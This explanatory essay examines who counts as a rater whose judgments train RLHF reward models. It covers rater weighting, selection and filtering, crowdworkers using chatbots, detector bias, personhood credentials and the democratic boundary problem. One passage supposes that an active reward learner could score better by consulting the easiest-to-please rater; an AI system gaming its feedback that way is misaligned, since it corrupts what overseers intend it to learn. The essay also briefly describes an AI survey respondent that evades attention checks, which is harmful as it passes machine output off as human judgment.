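# Who Counts as a Human Whose Feedback Trains an AI's Reward Signal

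## How human judgments become a reward, and where the question of membership enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. It suits tasks for which nobody can write a rule for a good output but most people can tell a better one from a worse one. People compare outputs, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their comparisons, and developers then train the AI system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) called RLHF the primary strategy that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google use to align their language models with human values.

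The people who make the comparisons are raters (papers also call them annotators, labellers or teachers). Raters are never everyone. Some procedure selects them, and it may give some raters more weight than others. This procedure is the recognition rule, whether people or a learned model apply it, and the people whose judgments it currently counts are the recognised group. When people apply the rule, the steps run in order: choose the raters, collect their judgments, train the model. When a learned model applies it, the process becomes circular, because the objective the model learns depends on a group the model itself selected.

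### From comparisons to a reward

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the process into collecting feedback, fitting the reward model and optimising the AI system against it. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, adds a step between the first two, in which somebody merges the judgments of raters who looked at the same outputs.

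To collect feedback, developers show a rater a prompt and two responses and ask which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of such judgments. Asked who South Africa's president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the rater preferred that answer. Comparing answers is usually much easier than writing an ideal one, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

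Developers then decide how to combine the judgments. If five raters saw the pair and split three to two, developers can keep all five judgments or only the majority's answer. Many prominent projects keep only the majority's answer, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026).

The reward model gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$. Raters never report such numbers, so the fit has to work backwards from their choices, and the usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons:

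$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$. This is 50 percent when the two rewards are equal and about 75 percent when the reward for $y$ is higher by 1.1. Fitting means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

Last, developers train the AI system (the "policy") to earn a high expected reward, minus a penalty for straying from the model they started with. The policy that does this best has a known form:

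$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a small $\tau$, a modest gap in reward produces a large shift in behaviour.

### What a weight does

Nothing in the Bradley-Terry formula records who did the judging. Liu and colleagues point out that it assumes every rater has the same underlying preferences. To see what depends on membership, put the raters back in. Let $D_i$ be the set of comparisons that rater $i$ judged, with $y^+$ the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one, and give each rater a weight $w_i$. The fit then maximises

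$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \sum_i w_i \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in D_i} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

Setting every $w_i$ to 1 recovers the ordinary method. Setting one of them to 0 removes that rater, so exclusion is simply the extreme case of weighting. (Equal weights do not mean equal influence, by the way: a rater who judged 5,000 pairs contributes a hundred times as many terms as one who judged 50.)

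In a simple example, two raters, Ada and Ben, each judge the same pair of answers once. Ada prefers the blunt answer and Ben prefers the gentle one. The difference $d$ is the reward of the blunt answer minus that of the gentle one. The fit maximises $w_A \log\sigma(d) + w_B \log\sigma(-d)$, and setting the derivative to zero gives $\sigma(d) = w_A/(w_A+w_B)$, or $d = \ln(w_A/w_B)$. The last column below is for a starting model that gave each answer half the time, with $\tau = 1/2$.

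| Ada's weight : Ben's weight | Reward gap $d$ | Reward model's predicted share for "blunt" | Blunt answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 : 1 | 1.10 | 75% | 90% |
| 9 : 1 | 2.20 | 90% | 99% |
| 1 : 3 | −1.10 | 25% | 10% |

Ada's and Ben's judgments are the same in every row. Only the weights changed, and this moved the system from almost always blunt to mostly gentle. The training step enlarged every difference that the weights produced.

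Researchers also put weights inside the probability. A common method, which Liu and colleagues review, multiplies the reward gap by a number $\beta$ for each rater, so the probability becomes $\sigma(\beta(r(x,y)-r(x,y')))$. At $\beta=0$ the rater is equally likely to pick either response, and at a high $\beta$ the rater almost always picks the one with the higher reward. This assumes that all raters report the same reward, with more or less noise. If Ben wants something different from Ada, the formula cannot represent that, and his disagreement shows up as unreliability.

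*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) goes further. It builds on direct preference optimization, a variant of RLHF that trains the policy straight from the comparisons without a separate reward model. Each comparison gets a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, and the probability of the recorded answer is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \Big(w_i - \frac{1}{2}\Big)\, m_i(\theta)$$

where $m_i(\theta)$ measures how far the answer agrees with the preference of the model being trained, whose parameters are $\theta$. A weight of 1 takes the answer at face value and a weight of 1/2 makes it uninformative. Below 1/2 the answer counts as evidence for the response that the rater rejected, which is worse, from the rater's point of view, than being ignored.

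### Feedback without raters

AI feedback uses a model in place of a human rater. The best-known form is Constitutional AI, introduced by Anthropic in 2022. As Conitzer and colleagues describe it, people write a list of principles (the "constitution"), and a feedback model receives a prompt, some of the principles and two responses labelled A and B. The probabilities it assigns to the two letters become a training example for the reward model. Early studies found that AI feedback does about as well as human feedback on benchmarks, or better, and Coyne adds that it is much cheaper. It has not entirely replaced human raters. Anthropic says in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it still engages workers for "preference selection", alongside post-training that aims at the values in Claude's constitution. Human judgment also enters AI feedback itself, through the people who wrote the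 principles and through the people, impossible to list, from whose writing the feedback model learned what the words mean.

### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Choosing whose judgments to include is separate from choosing how to combine them. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes three decisions that designers face if they want an AI system to act on the aggregate views of a society. Standing, a term from law, concerns whose values are included, measurement concerns how to find out what those people value, and aggregation concerns how to combine the results. In RLHF, recruitment and screening determine standing, the comparison task is the measurement, and aggregation consists of merging the judgments and fitting the Bradley-Terry model. Giving someone a weight $w_i$ of zero during aggregation also denies them standing.

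Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns its driving style from its occupants. This gives standing only to the occupants and leaves out everyone else, including people who would prefer the car to go slower and pollute less. One study he cites found that energy use per mile varied by 13 percent depending on how designers programmed the car.

Baum observed that work on AI ethics had concentrated on measurement, and social choice theory (the mathematical study of collective decisions) on aggregation. Later technical work has mostly kept to that division. For example, the survey by Halpern and colleagues reports that under ideal conditions Bradley-Terry fitting ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each response by its chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative. A response's chance of beating another is the probability that a rater drawn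 from a "target population of annotators" prefers it, and this result about aggregation takes that population as given. Choosing a different population can change the probabilities, and therefore the rewards.

Conitzer and colleagues are one exception. They devote a section to who should provide feedback, and they suggest representative samples, elected assemblies and delegated votes. But they start by assuming a population of stakeholders from which to sample or elect.

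Whether a low weight is unjust to a rater depends on what raters are for, and Coyne finds that developers seldom say. Raters may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, in which case dropping a rater who diverges from the designers is ordinary quality control. They may instead supply evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may hold some authority of their own, as a kind of "mini-legislature" that represents the public. A representative body loses its claim to authority if its organisers remove members for disagreeing, so giving raters a low weight for that reason can disenfranchise them.

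### The circle

Suppose now that the weights come from a model. Write $\theta_t$ for the model's parameters after round $t$ of training, and $r_t$ for the reward that the weighted fit then produces:

$$\theta_t \;\rightarrow\; w_i(\theta_t) \;\rightarrow\; r_t \;\rightarrow\; \theta_{t+1}$$

The model's parameters set the weights, the weights set the reward, and the reward shapes the next model, which sets the next weights. Developers normally repeat the steps of RLHF in practice, as Casper and colleagues note, but this process is circular because the parameters set the weights.

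Under a toy rule that no developer actually uses, each rater's next weight equals the share that the current reward model predicts for that rater's answer. If Ada and Ben start with weights of 3 to 1, the reward model predicts 75 percent for Ada's answer and 25 percent for Ben's, so the weights stay at 3 to 1 in every round. Starting weights of 1 to 3 persist in the same way. Neither rater's judgments differ between the two runs, so only the seed, meaning the starting weights, explains the different results. If the rule instead squares the predicted shares before turning them into weights, Ada's share grows from 75 percent to 90 and then to about 99, which leaves Ben with about 1 percent after two rounds. This arithmetic makes it easy to understand Baum's view that designers cannot leave the question of standing to the process itself.

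The circle comes in three versions, which differ in how much the model decides and in how far anyone has built them.

*Weights inferred from agreement.* Simple forms of this are in use. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), NVIDIA's dataset for training reward models, up to five raters judged each sample, and the developers kept only the three whose answers agreed most. They also removed the work of raters who seemed "untrusted" or who consistently agreed little with others. In total, filtering discarded about half of the annotations. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used the same three-rater rule and also dropped any sample on which even those three disagreed widely, on the ground that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something. These rules give each annotation a weight of 0 or 1. People chose the rules, so the model in training has no influence over the weights beyond having written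 some of the responses.

Researchers are still developing finer weights. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates a reliability score for each rater and a "latent true preference" for each comparison, then gives the most weight in training to pairs where reliable raters agree. The method in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* is closer to circular, because its weights appear in the same formula as the parameters of the model being trained. Without a penalty on the weights, the fit would push $w_i$ to 1 wherever an answer agreed with the model's current preference and to 0 wherever it disagreed, turning every dissenting answer into support for that preference.

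Researchers have developed learners that choose which rater to ask. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), the learner picks the rater whose answer should teach it most at each step. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) adds planning ahead and a cost for each consultation. At every step, the learner either acts on what it believes or consults a rater of its choice. In a simulated task of recommending conference papers, learners that chose both when and whom to ask did better than learners on a fixed schedule. Freedman and colleagues observe that almost all deployed systems treat feedback as if it came from one person, although raters and researchers in three well-known projects disagreed with one another 23 to 37 percent of the time.

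Their method assumes that all raters share the same values and differ only in accuracy and price. Under that assumption, the choice of rater affects how quickly the learner finds the answer, but not the answer itself. If raters' values differ, the choice partly determines what the learner learns, and the learner might even do better by its own measure if it consulted whoever was easiest to please.

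*A learned concept of "human" that is itself retrained.* In this version, a classifier decides whether a source of judgments is a human whose feedback counts. Its decisions determine what reaches the reward model, and the sources it accepts help train its successor. In the two versions above, somebody supplies a list of raters, and the model only weights them or picks from them. The complete loop is theoretical, but the idea has a practical motive because feedback can arrive through channels where no list exists. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whichever Twitter users talked to it, and Baum recounts how a vocal minority taught it obscenities. Paid work has a similar problem, since people increasingly pass their tasks to chatbots, as Casper and colleagues warned in 2023. A filter for such cases has to determine, for instance, whether people have given human feedback if they paste in a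 chatbot's verdict, or if they ask a chatbot for advice and then decide. In the full loop, the next filter would learn these distinctions from the cases the previous one accepted.

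## How developers choose raters and check that they are human

In practice, people still write most of the recognition rule, and they set the pass mark even though software does some of the screening. Raters are screened in several steps: the advertisement, the platform's entry requirements, a test, spot checks during the work and, increasingly, a check that a human is answering.

### From applicant to rater

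A developer first decides what kind of worker to look for. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, reviewed the advice on building datasets and examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets. They describe workers ranging from crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks on public platforms, to contractors experienced in such work, to experts in the subject. This choice already excludes most people, because those without an account on the platform never see the task.

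Many platforms also let developers set entry requirements, such as a minimum number of completed tasks or a minimum share of tasks that earlier clients accepted. Klie and colleagues report that Kummerfeld (2021) found no clear relation between these thresholds and the quality of the work. He also pointed out that newcomers have to do a lot of badly paid work to meet them.

Limits on language and country are easier to justify when the task needs them. Haber and colleagues (2023) wanted labels for online attacks in several languages, so they hired 14 people through the freelancing site Upwork. Twelve were native or near-native speakers of Indonesian, and all lived mainly in the country of their nationality. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) cite this study as an example of full reporting in *Who Annotates in NLP?*

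Next comes a qualification test. Applicants do a small set of tasks, and the developer compares their answers with known ones or has experts judge them. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, shows in detail how this can work. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. They wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful outputs, and they screened candidates in four ways:

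- Candidates flagged sensitive text, and the researchers measured how often the flags matched their own.
- Candidates ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, again for comparison with the researchers' rankings.
- Candidates wrote responses to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
- Candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. The researchers asked this because, for legal reasons, they could not hire by demographic group.

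The final choice was subjective, with soft cutoffs of 75 percent agreement on the flags and the rankings and a score of 6 out of 7 for the writing. The agreement cutoffs were demanding, since researchers in an earlier project on summarising text had agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

The team also hired a second group from the same vendors without screening them, and used these raters only for evaluation. The screened raters agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time and the unscreened raters 77.3 percent, so choosing people who matched the researchers had not made the raters agree more with one another. Both groups clearly preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of the older GPT-3. In a separate experiment, the team split its raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the raters they were trained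 on 72.4 percent of the time, and those of the left-out group 69.6 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the results did not depend on a few individuals, but much weaker evidence that they would hold for people the vendors would never have supplied.

Only 19 raters answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 percent each (about four people), followed by American at 17 percent. At least 96 percent of their prompts were in English.

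Developers keep checking raters after hiring them. They insert control questions with known answers, or attention checks, which are easy instructions that only a careless worker should miss. They may also compare each rater's answers with the majority's, a practice that has its own statistical methods and problems. Klie and colleagues list the usual responses to a poor score as retraining the rater, sending the batch back, or removing the rater from the project.

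Removing raters can change the result even when the reason for removing them seems neutral. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked in two datasets for raters who contradicted themselves. They found pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a gap of 15 points or more on a 100-point scale as an inconsistency. The median rater in the PRISM dataset was inconsistent on more than half of these pairs. One rater gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions.

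In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various prompts were. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. The link between consistency and high scores may partly be arithmetic, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Still, filtering for consistency removed a disproportionate number of people with permissive views. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so Ghafouri and colleagues could not have used them to identify the inconsistent raters in advance. Nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves reward models.

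### Three roles, and what each permits

The three roles that Coyne distinguishes (extension, evidence and authority) call for different raters and different grounds for removing them. The table separates evidence about facts from evidence about what a community thinks.

| Role of the raters | Whom to choose | Useful checks | Removal for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers' judgment | People likely to judge as the designers would | Designers' own labels; agreement among raters | Justified if the divergence is large |
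| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement among raters | Justified if it reveals a lack of knowledge |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or people who know the community well | Neither designers' labels nor agreement | Defeats the purpose |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Neither designers' labels nor agreement | Destroys the group's claim to authority |

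Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, which explains why the 75 percent cutoffs make sense. Their question about cultural groups fits less well, because it was meant to find people who knew things the researchers did not, while the agreement tests favoured people who shared their judgements. Coyne counts this as a minor case of "self-defeat", in which parts of a procedure work against each other.

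Anthropic's researchers, in work also published in 2022, instead let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. They chose raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their dialogues. They did not filter raters by agreement, though they banned a small number whose work was very poor. Coyne reads this as evidence, but adds that the researchers weakened it somewhat by discussing hard cases with the raters in a shared channel.

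Authority is the hardest role to establish. Developers recruit the raters, write their instructions and pay them, so an obvious objection is that raters cannot have authority over their employers. Coyne replies that organisations can give other bodies the power to make decisions that bind them, as governments do with independent agencies. The comparison holds only if developers give up the power to remove raters at will.

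Coyne advises using different raters for different questions. Developers can reasonably set a chatbot's tone themselves, but questions about medication doses should go to people with the relevant knowledge, and the question of whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy should go to representatives of the public. He also warns against "misattribution", in which a company advertises expert or public judgment while keeping control of the outcome. The raters then appear partly responsible for harm, although the responsibility remains with the company.

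OpenAI chose people for their medical knowledge when it built HealthBench (2025), a test of how models handle medical conversations. The criteria for scoring answers were written by 262 physicians who had between them practised in 60 countries. But HealthBench is an evaluation, so we can learn little from it about who supplies the comparisons ordinarily used in training.

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues also asked about 1,000 members of the American public to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and then trained a model on the result. In *Collective Alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave and compared their rankings of answers with its Model Spec, which sets out the behaviour it wants. Where the two disagreed, OpenAI decided whether to change the Model Spec, so in Coyne's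 terms the participants gave evidence about public opinion while OpenAI kept the authority.

### What researchers report about their raters

Outsiders can judge a recognition rule only if somebody describes it. Kunilovskaya and colleagues measured how often papers do this in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers published in the field's main venues between 2018 and 2025 for 34 terms such as "human evaluation" and "crowdworker". The search found 1,995 candidate papers, of which 1,603 described human annotation that the researchers could code. These papers contained 2,667 annotation tasks.

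A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read each paper and filled in a 26-category form for every task. To test the method, the researchers had people code 41 other papers by hand and settle their disagreements. The model's answers matched the answers they agreed on 79.9 percent of the time, about as often as two human coders matched each other (79.2 percent).

| Share of tasks for which the paper reported… | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
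|---|---|---|
| where the raters came from | 87% | 92% |
| raters' education | 22% | 47% |
| raters' language proficiency | 18% | 26% |
| training of raters | 13% | 21% |
| raters' country of residence | 12% | 15% |
| raters' gender | 1% | 8% |
| raters' age | 1% | 7% |
| raters' political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| filtering after collection | 28% | 24% |

Papers usually identify the source of their raters in broad terms, such as "crowdworkers" or "students", and seldom give details that would show whose views the data contain. A rater's background matters most on subjective matters such as hate speech, but papers on these did not report more overall. Papers that used people to evaluate a model's output consistently reported less than papers that built a dataset. The conferences introduced a checklist for responsible research in 2022, but reporting had already been improving and improved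 more slowly afterwards.

The share of crowdsourced tasks with reported screening of workers rose from roughly half to roughly seven in ten. As a share of all tasks, those with reported screening of crowdworkers fell from 24 to 18 percent, because crowdsourcing itself fell from 47 to 25 percent.

The filtering figures are less reliable than the others. Human coders agreed on this category only slightly more often than chance would predict, mostly because papers describe filtering so vaguely. Researchers may also have filtered raters without reporting it. The survey covers published research, so it cannot show what companies do when they train commercial models. The gap in reporting still matters a good deal to the question of who has standing, because a reader of a typical paper cannot tell which people a filter removed, or whether there was one.

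### Raters who use AI

Recruitment and testing establish that a suitable person holds the account, but not that this person made the judgments. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large crowdsourcing platform, to summarise research abstracts. They used keystroke records and a classifier for machine-written text to estimate that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated that around 30 percent did so on a similar task when they had no instructions about using a model. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half.

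Later figures vary widely. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a series of surveys with 250 participants and found AI-assisted answers in under 10 percent of cases on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, and in over 80 percent on Mechanical Turk. Countermeasures reduced AI use but did not necessarily improve the data. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that 34 percent of participants on a major platform said they had used a language model for open-ended questions. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that such submissions are rare, highly concentrated and routinely approved.

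These results conflict less than they seem to, because people who have used a chatbot before may not have used one for the task being studied, and the platforms attract different workers. Finding that only a few people use chatbots is less reassuring for reward models than for opinion surveys. A survey takes one response from each person, while a few raters using chatbots could work fast enough to supply a large share of all comparisons.

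Researchers mostly rely on their own impressions to catch this. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers. Forty-four of the 100 had noticed AI use, and the most experienced had noticed it most often, which suggests that others had missed it. Among the 44, the commonest signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, each named by 64 percent. Only five people had used an automated detector. In response, 39 percent had rejected submissions and the same share had blocked workers, while 30 percent had taken no action against anyone. (Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI to fill in parts of this very survey.)

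Blocking workers whose prose seems too smooth is also a way of deciding who is human, but a poor one. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot yet reliably tell human free-text answers from AI-assisted ones. Detection is even harder for the comparisons that train reward models, because raters only click on the answer they prefer and leave no writing to examine. It is uncertain whether raters use chatbots as often for these comparisons as for writing. Veselovsky and colleagues cautioned that their estimate of chatbot use might not apply to tasks less suited to language models.

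How much it matters that a rater copies a chatbot's answers depends on the rater's role. If raters extend the designers' judgment, copying from a chatbot that predicts that judgment accurately does little damage, although the developer could have bought AI feedback directly for less. If raters are supposed to show what a community thinks, the damage is serious, because several studies have found that AI-assisted answers are more alike than human ones. If raters hold authority, a copied verdict resembles a vote cast by someone who isn't registered to vote.

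### Respondents with no person behind them

Software can also take a survey without human involvement. The political scientist Sean Westwood demonstrated this in 2025 with an AI respondent that kept to an assigned demographic profile, stored its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent, and wrote at the profile's education level. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. These checks were designed to catch careless humans, and language models rarely make the mistakes they detect.

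Westwood's experiment shows what is possible and does not measure how often it happens. Other researchers have disputed in print whether AI contamination of surveys is real and substantial, and Xu and Malkin found no participant who used an AI agent to operate the browser. The incentive is plain enough, though, when a completed survey pays more than the computation costs. (A person who runs many such respondents could also try to steer the result, which is a matter of capture.)

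Newer checks use tasks that people still do better than machines. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a comparison of human participants with 240 runs of AI agents, in which 98 percent of participants on Prolific passed a video check, compared with 17 percent of the agents. At those rates, agents would make up about 0.9 percent of those who pass if they were 5 percent of applicants, and about 15 percent if they were half. *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025) proposes a check based on the human ability to perceive motion, which its developers tried on multimodal models and on 182 people. Such checks become less useful as models improve, and visual tests exclude some people with impaired sight.

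*An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) cautions that text detectors give only probabilities, which vary with the kind of text and the version of the model. Detectors can also make more mistakes about some people than about others. In 2023 Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled about 61 percent of these essays as machine-written, but they were nearly always right about essays by American pupils. Detectors have improved since then, but a developer who knows only the overall error rate cannot tell whether such a gap remains.

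### How unequal errors change the pool

A much smaller gap is enough to change who is in the pool. Suppose 1,000 applicants, all human, want to be raters, and 800 are native English speakers and 200 are not. Each time a detector runs, it wrongly rejects 2 percent of the native speakers and 12 percent of the non-native speakers, and it permanently removes everyone it rejects. Suppose also that 45 percent of the native speakers and 90 percent of the non-native speakers prefer gentle answers to blunt ones.

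If $s_0$ is the non-native speakers' share at the start, $s_k$ their share after $k$ checks, and $f_N$ and $f_O$ the false-rejection rates for native speakers and others, then

$$\frac{s_k}{1-s_k} = \frac{s_0}{1-s_0}\left(\frac{1-f_O}{1-f_N}\right)^{k}$$

With these numbers the bracket is 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90, so every check cuts the ratio of non-native to native speakers by a tenth.

| Number of checks | Native speakers left | Others left | Others' share | Pool's preference for "gentle" |
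|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 200 | 20.0% | 54% |
| 1 | 784 | 176 | 18.3% | 53% |
| 5 | 723 | 106 | 12.7% | 51% |
| 10 | 654 | 56 | 7.9% | 49% |

One check does little harm, but after ten checks the pool's majority preference has switched from gentle to blunt. Nobody has changed their mind, and nobody intended to exclude anyone. A developer who trusted the detector would record that it had caught about 290 bots, even though there were none.

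The calculation assumes that errors are independent across checks. If the detector keeps making the same mistake about the same people, most of the loss comes at the first check and less at later ones. A developer could test for this by running the detector on people known to be human and comparing rejection rates between groups. That requires a record of who belongs to which group, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues found raters' language proficiency reported for only about a quarter of the tasks they surveyed.

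### Personhood credentials

Another approach is to have people prove once that they are human, rather than to judge each of their answers. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes a personhood credential as a digital token that lets its holder show an online service that they are a real person without revealing which person. By definition, an issuer gives each person at most one credential, and neither the issuer nor the services can trace what the holder does with it, even if they pool their records.

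In one possible scheme, a person enrols with an issuer, such as a government office, which checks that they are real and have not enrolled before. The check might use identity documents, a meeting in person or a biometric scan. The person's device creates a matching pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private one and sends the public one to the issuer, who adds it to a list. To join a rating platform, the device produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that it holds the private key to an entry on the list without revealing which entry. It also produces a pseudonym that is always the same on that platform and different on every other. The platform can therefore refuse the same person a second account but cannot link their account to their activity elsewhere.

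This would avoid some of the errors in the example above, since nobody would lose a place because of their prose style. But it would exclude some people at enrolment instead. By World Bank estimates, 800 to 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Others have no suitable device, have fingerprints or irises that scanners read badly, or have good reason to avoid the authority that issues the credential. Having several issuers with different requirements would reach more people, but a person could then collect a credential from each, which would weaken the limit of one per person.

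The proof also shows only that somebody enrolled and that their key is now in use. The holder may have sold the key, lent it to a relative, or left an AI agent to work under it. A rater who pastes in a chatbot's verdict passes as easily as one who reads both answers and thinks about them.

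## Why a group cannot settle its own membership by vote

A personhood credential can show that a rater is a person, but not that this person's judgments ought to count. Political theorists know a version of this question as the boundary problem: how can a people decide democratically who belongs to it? The British lawyer Ivor Jennings put the difficulty in one sentence in 1956: "The people cannot decide until someone decides who are the people." In 1970 the political scientist Robert Dahl complained that the great philosophers of democracy had almost totally neglected the matter. Frederick Whelan gave the problem its name in 1983 and argued that democratic theory cannot solve it. His argument runs as follows:

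1. A group wants to settle by vote who its members are.
2. To hold the vote, it needs a list of people who may take part.
3. A different list could produce a different result, so the list needs a justification.
4. If only a vote can justify the list, the group must first vote on who goes on it.
5. That earlier vote needs a list of its own, which returns the argument to step 3.

Each vote on who belongs to the group requires an earlier vote on who may take part, and so on without end. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, uses the case of Northern Ireland to show that this problem arises in practice. Voters in Northern Ireland and the Irish Republic approved the Good Friday Agreement by referendum, while the government acted on behalf of people in Great Britain. An old-style unionist would have preferred a vote in the whole United Kingdom, or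 perhaps in Northern Ireland alone, and a nationalist would have called either option gerrymandering. Both could be sincere democrats, but they could not settle the matter by voting because they disagreed about who should vote.

The regress of votes on who may vote need not end with everybody included, because nothing guarantees that the electorate grows with each step. Arrhenius (2004) said in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* that the regress obviously ended there, but he later withdrew the claim for this reason. A group that starts by including everybody stops the regress by a decision that nobody voted on.

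Arrhenius mainly objects to step 4. Whelan assumes that only a vote may settle who takes part, and Arrhenius sees no reason to accept this. If democracy is a method of making decisions, the goal that justified using it should also determine who votes. A utilitarian, for example, would give the vote to whichever people would produce the most welfare by having it. If democracy is an ideal of fairly distributed power, argument and evidence should settle its proper boundary, as with any other claim in philosophy. This ends the regress by relying on a theory, but theorists disagree about which theory is right.

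### Letting the group define itself

The economist Joseph Schumpeter held in 1942 that every people must define itself. He thought outsiders might disapprove of a society that excludes people because of their religion, sex or race, but should not call it undemocratic. He saw democracy as only a method, in which leaders compete for votes, and a method can work the same way whoever uses it. His position also has the advantage that no outside authority has to decide who belongs.

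Michael Walzer gives the idea more moral weight by arguing that a community must control admission to keep a character of its own. Defenders of this view add that without such control, a community could not sustain shared projects such as generous welfare programmes.

*The boundary problem in democratic theory* (Song, 2012) recounts Dahl's objection that Schumpeter's position leads to absurdities. Britain would arguably have counted as a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote, and so would the American South while it kept black people from voting. At the limit, three people could vote themselves the only citizens of a country and call the result a democracy.

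Walzer's version has a different weakness. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, points out that an appeal to self-determination takes for granted who the "self" is. He imagines a world of two states and five groups of equal size. Groups A, B and C want C to live with D and E, but D and E want to keep C out. Either a vote of all five groups or a vote of D and E alone would be an act of self-determination, but C gets in with 60 percent of the first vote and is unanimously excluded by the second.

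### Including everyone affected

Dahl suggested in 1970 that the best general rule was to include everyone whose interests a decision affects. This fits many ordinary judgments. In Arrhenius's example, Icelanders should have no vote on the school curriculum in Waco, Texas, but they might have a legitimate complaint if Waco's teachers used a hair spray that destroyed the ozone layer. Arrhenius also mentions Barsebäck, a nuclear power station that Sweden built across the water from Copenhagen. The whole city lies within 40 kilometres of the plant, but the Danes had hardly any say in where it was built.

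But whom a decision affects can depend on what the group decides. Take a choice between two policies, with numbers for how much each is worth to groups X and Y:

| | Value to X | Value to Y |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 10 | −10 |
| Policy 2 | 5 | 0 |

Y should have a say if X chooses policy 1, which would harm Y badly, but seems to have no claim to take part if X chooses policy 2, which would not affect Y. So it looks as if nobody can know whether to include Y until X has decided. In 2007, Robert Goodin proposed including everyone who might be affected by any possible outcome of any possible question, which means virtually everyone in the world on every question. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* defends this as the only coherent reading of the all-affected principle, and concludes that the principle then cannot draw boundaries, which was its purpose.

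Arrhenius gives up less. He says that people have a stake in a decision if the options differ in value for them, whichever option wins. For a set of options $o$ with value $v_i(o)$ to person $i$, one way to write this is

$$s_i = \max_o v_i(o) - \min_o v_i(o)$$

In the example, Y has 10 units at stake and X has 5, which anyone can work out before the vote. If power is proportional to stakes, as Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey propose, Y gets two-thirds of the power.

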